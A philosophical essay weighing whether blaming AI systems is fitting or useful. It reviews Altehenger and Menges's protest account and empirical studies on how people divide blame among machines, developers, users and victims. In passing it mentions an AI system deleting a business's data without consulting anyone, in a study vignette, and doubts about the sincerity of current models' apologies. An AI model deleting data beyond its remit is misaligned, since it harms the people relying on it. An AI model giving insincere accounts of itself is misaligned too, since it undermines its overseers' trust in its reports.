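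Altehenger and Menges don't clearly separate these two complaints, and the pedestrian can get the benefits they describe without making the more ambitious one. She can stand up for her safety, and let her neighbours know that she cares about theirs, by demanding that someone take the car off the road. Their example gives her good reason to protest about the car, but much less reason to blame the car itself.

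### A harmless mistake

Altehenger and Menges recognise that a response can be useful but unfitting. They say that blame is fully appropriate only if it is permissible, fitting and deserved, and they accept that AI systems may not be blameworthy. (List sees no obstacle in principle to a blameworthy machine, but they don't rely on him.) A common objection to blaming someone who isn't blameworthy is that blame hurts, so blaming them would be unfair or undeserved. But as far as Altehenger and Menges can see, blame doesn't hurt a machine. It causes no pain and probably frustrates no desire, and it isn't clear that a machine has any interests for blame to set back, so the usual moral objection no longer applies.

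This is a reasonable answer to the objection that blaming a machine is unfair, but not to the objection that it is a mistake. Suppose you silently resent a man in another country for burgling your house, and he didn't do it. He will never know, and your resentment does him no harm. You are still wrong about him, and you would have to change your mind if you learned that he was in hospital that night. Similarly, if the car made no claim about pedestrians, someone who resents it for regarding her life as worth little is wrong about the car, even though her resentment can't hurt it.

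Altehenger and Menges allow that we could sometimes have sufficient reason to blame an AI system even if the blame has, in a sense, "misfired". They might say that a harmless mistake is worth making if it does enough good. But it is hard to make this mistake on purpose. A woman who faces down a burglar may be proud of her courage, but she will feel foolish if the burglar turns out to be a coat on a hook. In the same way, a pedestrian who is convinced that the car has no opinion of her can't get much reassurance from standing up to it. Her shouting could still have other benefits, such as showing her neighbours that she cares about pedestrians. But the benefit to her self-respect seems to depend on her believing that there was something in the car to stand up to.

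The argument also works better for what people say than for what they feel, because people can decide to say something to help someone, but they can't decide to resent a car because resentment would be good for the neighbourhood.

### Machines that answer back

Altehenger and Menges's remarks about what AI systems can say are now out of date, as the journal accepted their paper in April 2023. They thought it implausible that anyone could have a proper moral conversation with the systems of the time, because not even the designers understood why a system reached one conclusion rather than another. In a footnote, they said that ChatGPT couldn't explain or justify its decisions either, and they doubted that it could ask for forgiveness.

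Current models do all of this readily. We can still doubt whether their answers are accurate or sincere, and the investigation of Mythos 5 gives some reason to. So this part of the paper's argument needs amending, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the paper had already argued that we can usefully talk *about* a machine that can't talk to us.

A machine that replies to protest creates a risk that a silent self-driving car doesn't. A pedestrian who gets no response from the car will complain to her neighbours, the company or the council, and her protest does most of its good by reaching them. Someone who complains to a chatbot gets a courteous apology within seconds and may stop there. Nobody else then hears that the chatbot wronged her, and unless the developer collects and acts on such complaints, the next user may get the same treatment. This risk may grow as machines get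 better at replying, because more people may settle for a machine's acknowledgement, which is worth less than one from any of the people they could have told.

### Making sense of an injury

Victims may also need their reactive attitudes to make sense of the harms they suffer. Rebera (2024), in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, argues that people do this partly by regulating these attitudes. They keep or withdraw their resentment as they learn more about what the other person did and why, and what that person is like.

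Suppose a driver hits Nadia on a crossing and breaks her leg, and she is furious with him. Her fury may turn to pity if she learns that he had a seizure, and will probably harden if he was reading his messages. Either way, she understands something about what happened to her. If a driverless car hits her, she may not know what to find out. She can't tell whether the car had anything like a motive, or whether to be angry with it, with someone at the company, or with nobody.

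Rebera calls the resulting damage a hermeneutic harm, which roughly means that it affects the victim's ability to interpret what has happened to her. This harm adds to the original injury, and it can occur whether or not there is a real responsibility gap. An engineer may be plainly to blame for ignoring a warning about the car, but Nadia may still be unable to make sense of her injury if nobody tells her what the engineer did.

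On Rebera's account, anger helps people because it changes with what they find out. If we encouraged Nadia to blame the car only because it would do her good, nothing she learned about how the car works would help her decide whether to keep blaming it. Blaming the car would give her an outlet for her anger without helping her understand her injury. An investigation would probably help her more, if it explained in plain terms why the car didn't stop and who had decided what.

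Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, doubts that we lose anything important if we can't blame machines. Gogoshin assumes that machines can't be morally responsible in the traditional sense, and so that responsibility gaps arise. But Gogoshin thinks our practices of blame are already flawed and harmful, which many philosophers overlook when they take for granted that these gaps threaten something precious. On this view, the main aims of those practices are to get people to behave responsibly and to take responsibility for what they do, and AI systems don't threaten the goods that matter here. Gogoshin thinks the most important issues with AI are how moral decisions get made and which people and agendas are behind the machines.

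This would be some comfort to Nadia. The company could make its cars safer and own up to what it had done without anybody blaming a car. But neither aim is chiefly about the victim. Gogoshin says that protest accounts share the call-and-response structure of communicative accounts. Smith's account does, but Talbert's prisoners weren't calling for a response from the guards. If protest can be valuable simply because it rejects what a wrong implies about its victim, Gogoshin's two aims leave out that value.

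Even so, Nadia needn't lose this good. Her neighbours, a court or the company can all say that nobody should have exposed her to such a car. She is sure to miss only an acknowledgement from the car itself, which had nothing to acknowledge if it made no judgment about her.

### Three replies about the real culprits

Blaming an AI system may also deflect attention from a designer or company that deserves the blame. Altehenger and Menges accept this as a valid worry and make three replies.

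They first point out that they have defended only a *pro tanto* reason to blame the machine, which the risk of deflecting blame from the company may outweigh. So we should sometimes blame only the company, even if blaming the machine would also make sense. This is consistent, but it leaves open how often the reason to blame the machine would outweigh the risk. If blaming machines usually protected companies, it would hardly ever do so.

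They add that sometimes nobody else is blameworthy, so there is no culprit to protect. But people rarely know this right after the harm happens. The company usually has most of the evidence and the most to gain from persuading everyone that no one could have foreseen the accident. Someone who blames the machine because they think there is a responsibility gap may have believed the company too soon.

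Finally, they think that blaming the machine can be worthwhile even when there is a real culprit, because he may be out of reach while the victim needs support immediately. Whoever designed the robot waiter, for example, is not in the restaurant, and somebody ought to speak up for the customers it has passed over. But a diner could show just as much solidarity without blaming the robot, by saying to those customers, "You were here first, and this is disgraceful", and then telling the manager to switch the robot off.

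Wasserziehr is much more worried in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*. Some public figures have begun to imply that AI itself is responsible for what it produces, and Wasserziehr thinks this is dangerous because it makes us forget that people with clear interests, often corporate ones, built the technology. The more we humanise AI, the more easily those people can dodge responsibility.

Altehenger and Menges can reply that they don't ask anyone to think of a machine as a moral agent. But people who hear a pedestrian blame a car won't know whether she means that the car is a moral agent or only that blaming it is useful. Researchers have some evidence about whether those people then blame the company less.

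### Can people hide behind machines?

When Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, passengers noticed that Lufthansa's fares had risen sharply. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The president of Germany's competition authority answered that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether this is true in practice.

In one experiment, 149 people at a German university solved logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether to use their own answers to determine a third person's bonus or to delegate. Some could delegate to another participant, and others to an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the participants did. The people whose bonuses were at stake could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4, and they said in advance what they would do in each case.

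If the algorithm lost them the bonus, they gave the person who had relied on it about €1.30 on average, compared with about €0.85 for someone in the same group whose own answers had lost it. Delegating to another person made no significant difference. So people seem to have been more lenient towards those who had used a machine. The difference was small, though, and only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), and Feier and colleagues tested it within each group without directly comparing the two groups. They also didn't ask anyone whether they blamed the algorithm, so they found some evidence that using a machine can protect people, but not that blaming one does.

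*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with a total of 1,153 participants. Participants read about an AI system that turned down a job applicant or gave a hospital patient low priority. They then rated how much blame the system, its developer and its user deserved, from 0 to 6, and explained in their own words how much they blamed the system.

Participants who said the machine was to blame, or who stressed its part in the decision, blamed the developer about a third of a point more than others did, and blamed the user about the same. Lima and colleagues conclude that their findings don't support the fear that developers will escape blame if people blame AI.

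That conclusion is a little too reassuring. Lima and colleagues didn't assign participants to blame the machine, so perhaps some were more willing to blame everybody. Another of their results is evidence against the conclusion. Participants who didn't mention the developer or user when explaining their judgment of the machine blamed it more, and on average they judged the people somewhat less harshly. Still, if blaming a machine did much to protect its developer, we would expect clearer signs of it here.

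### Where the machine's share goes

A third approach lets people blame the machine and then removes that option. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. Each participant judged two of the four cases, dividing the fault among the victim, the company that provided the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told participants that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

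About 36 per cent of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. What they did with that share afterwards varied a good deal. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three people began with exactly the same division and ended up with different ones:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
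| Another | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first of these three gave the AI's whole share to the company. A participant in another case explained a similar choice by saying, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." But in 73 per cent of the judgments that had given the AI some fault, participants moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user. That figure includes people who, like the second participant, scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. It falls to 27 per cent if only increases beyond such scaling are counted.

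Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage", but some of it may not be a mistake. In two of their four cases, the company had done nothing to cause the harm, so there is no obvious reason for it to take on the AI's share of the blame. They also had no comparison group without the option of blaming the AI, and they trained participants to judge legal fault, which differs from moral blame.

When participants could no longer blame the AI, they often blamed the user or the victim more. Blaming the AI may therefore have protected the victim as well as the company, which is a point in favour of Altehenger and Menges. A person who has lost her data to an AI system may be better off if people blame the AI than if they say she should have made a backup.

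One participant reasoned as Wasserziehr fears, giving the AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the data without checking with anyone and seeing no need to blame the company separately. But the study gives little support to the idea that people blame AI because they humanise it. The share of fault participants gave the AI was at most weakly related to how much they thought the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel.

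Two other studies also suggest that blame doesn't simply move from people to machines. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants who considered moral mistakes made at work held a person more responsible when his teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants still saw developers as causes of the harm when the AI had played the leading part. Telling them about the developer made them judge the human user less severely, but hardly changed their view of the AI.

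If these findings hold up, companies may benefit less when people blame the machine than when they blame the person nearest to it. Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for accidents they could hardly have prevented. Someone who wants to protest without letting the company off would then do better to mention the company than to avoid blaming the machine.

The law can also reduce the damage. Nguyen and colleagues propose that when a careless company and a careless user cause harm together, the victim should be able to recover full compensation from either one. Then it would matter less if jurors blamed a user who had no money. This rule wouldn't help a victim whom the jurors had blamed instead.

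### Are these people protesting?

If blame is protest against what an act implies, people should blame a machine more when its conduct implies something worse. Lima and colleagues happened to test this. In some versions of their stories, the AI system gave an innocuous reason for rejecting an applicant, such as her lack of experience. In others, the stated reason was that she was a woman. Participants blamed the developer and the user more when the reason was sexist, but across the three studies taken together, they didn't blame the machine more.

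So these participants don't seem to have been protesting against a claim the machine had made about women. Perhaps they attributed the sexism to the people who had built and used it. Or they may have blamed the machine only as a cause, in the way Chislenko describes, and a machine that turns someone down is equally the cause whatever reason it gives. Lima and colleagues deliberately let participants decide what "blame" meant, and they acknowledge that people may have used the word differently for machines and for people.

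Studies of this kind can't establish whether blaming a machine is fitting. They ask people to react to a short story that doesn't reveal whether the machine made judgments about anybody. If all 1,153 participants had blamed the machine, that would show that people readily blame machines, but they might all have been mistaken. Likewise, if many people refuse to blame machines, that doesn't show that blaming them is unfitting. In these studies, the best predictor of whether someone blamed the machine was whether they thought machines could be blamed at all, which is the question in dispute.

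Such studies are better suited to questions about usefulness and risk, because whether a company escapes accountability depends on whom people blame. Even for those questions, it would help to know what people do when an AI system has harmed them, not just how they rate a stranger's misfortune on a scale.

### Complaints as data

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article, try to keep the benefits of blaming AI without accepting that AI is ever responsible. They think that an institution should treat blame as a sign that something has gone wrong and try to work out what. They distinguish three kinds of complaint:

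- People may say that they don't understand how the system works, which suggests that it isn't transparent enough.
- They may say that it overruled them or that they couldn't intervene, which suggests that it has taken over decisions that people should make.
- They may condemn what it did as unethical or dangerous, which suggests that its design or use has breached a shared standard.

The main example is a lawsuit that families of deceased patients brought against the American insurer UnitedHealth in 2023. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict systematically denied patients care that their doctors had approved. They also allege that the company knew that 90 per cent of its denials were wrong, and counted on almost nobody appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. It says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision about coverage. So this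 company, at least, isn't trying to shift the blame onto the algorithm.

Killoran and Park give an institution a good reason to listen to people who blame its software, even if it thinks they have chosen the wrong target. If a daughter says an insurer's algorithm killed her mother, the insurer misses the point of her complaint if it replies that algorithms can't kill anyone. Killoran and Park think it should ask who decided to rely on the algorithm and what they knew about its errors.

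But they also describe blame as "telemetry", readings that engineers collect from a machine, which is an odd way to treat a protest. An insurer could log the daughter's complaint, find and correct the fault, and never write to her. It would have learned from her complaint, and other patients would be safer. But it would have taken what Strawson called the objective attitude towards her, treating her anger as a symptom to investigate when it owes her an answer. The insurer can acknowledge what happened to her mother, even if the algorithm cannot.
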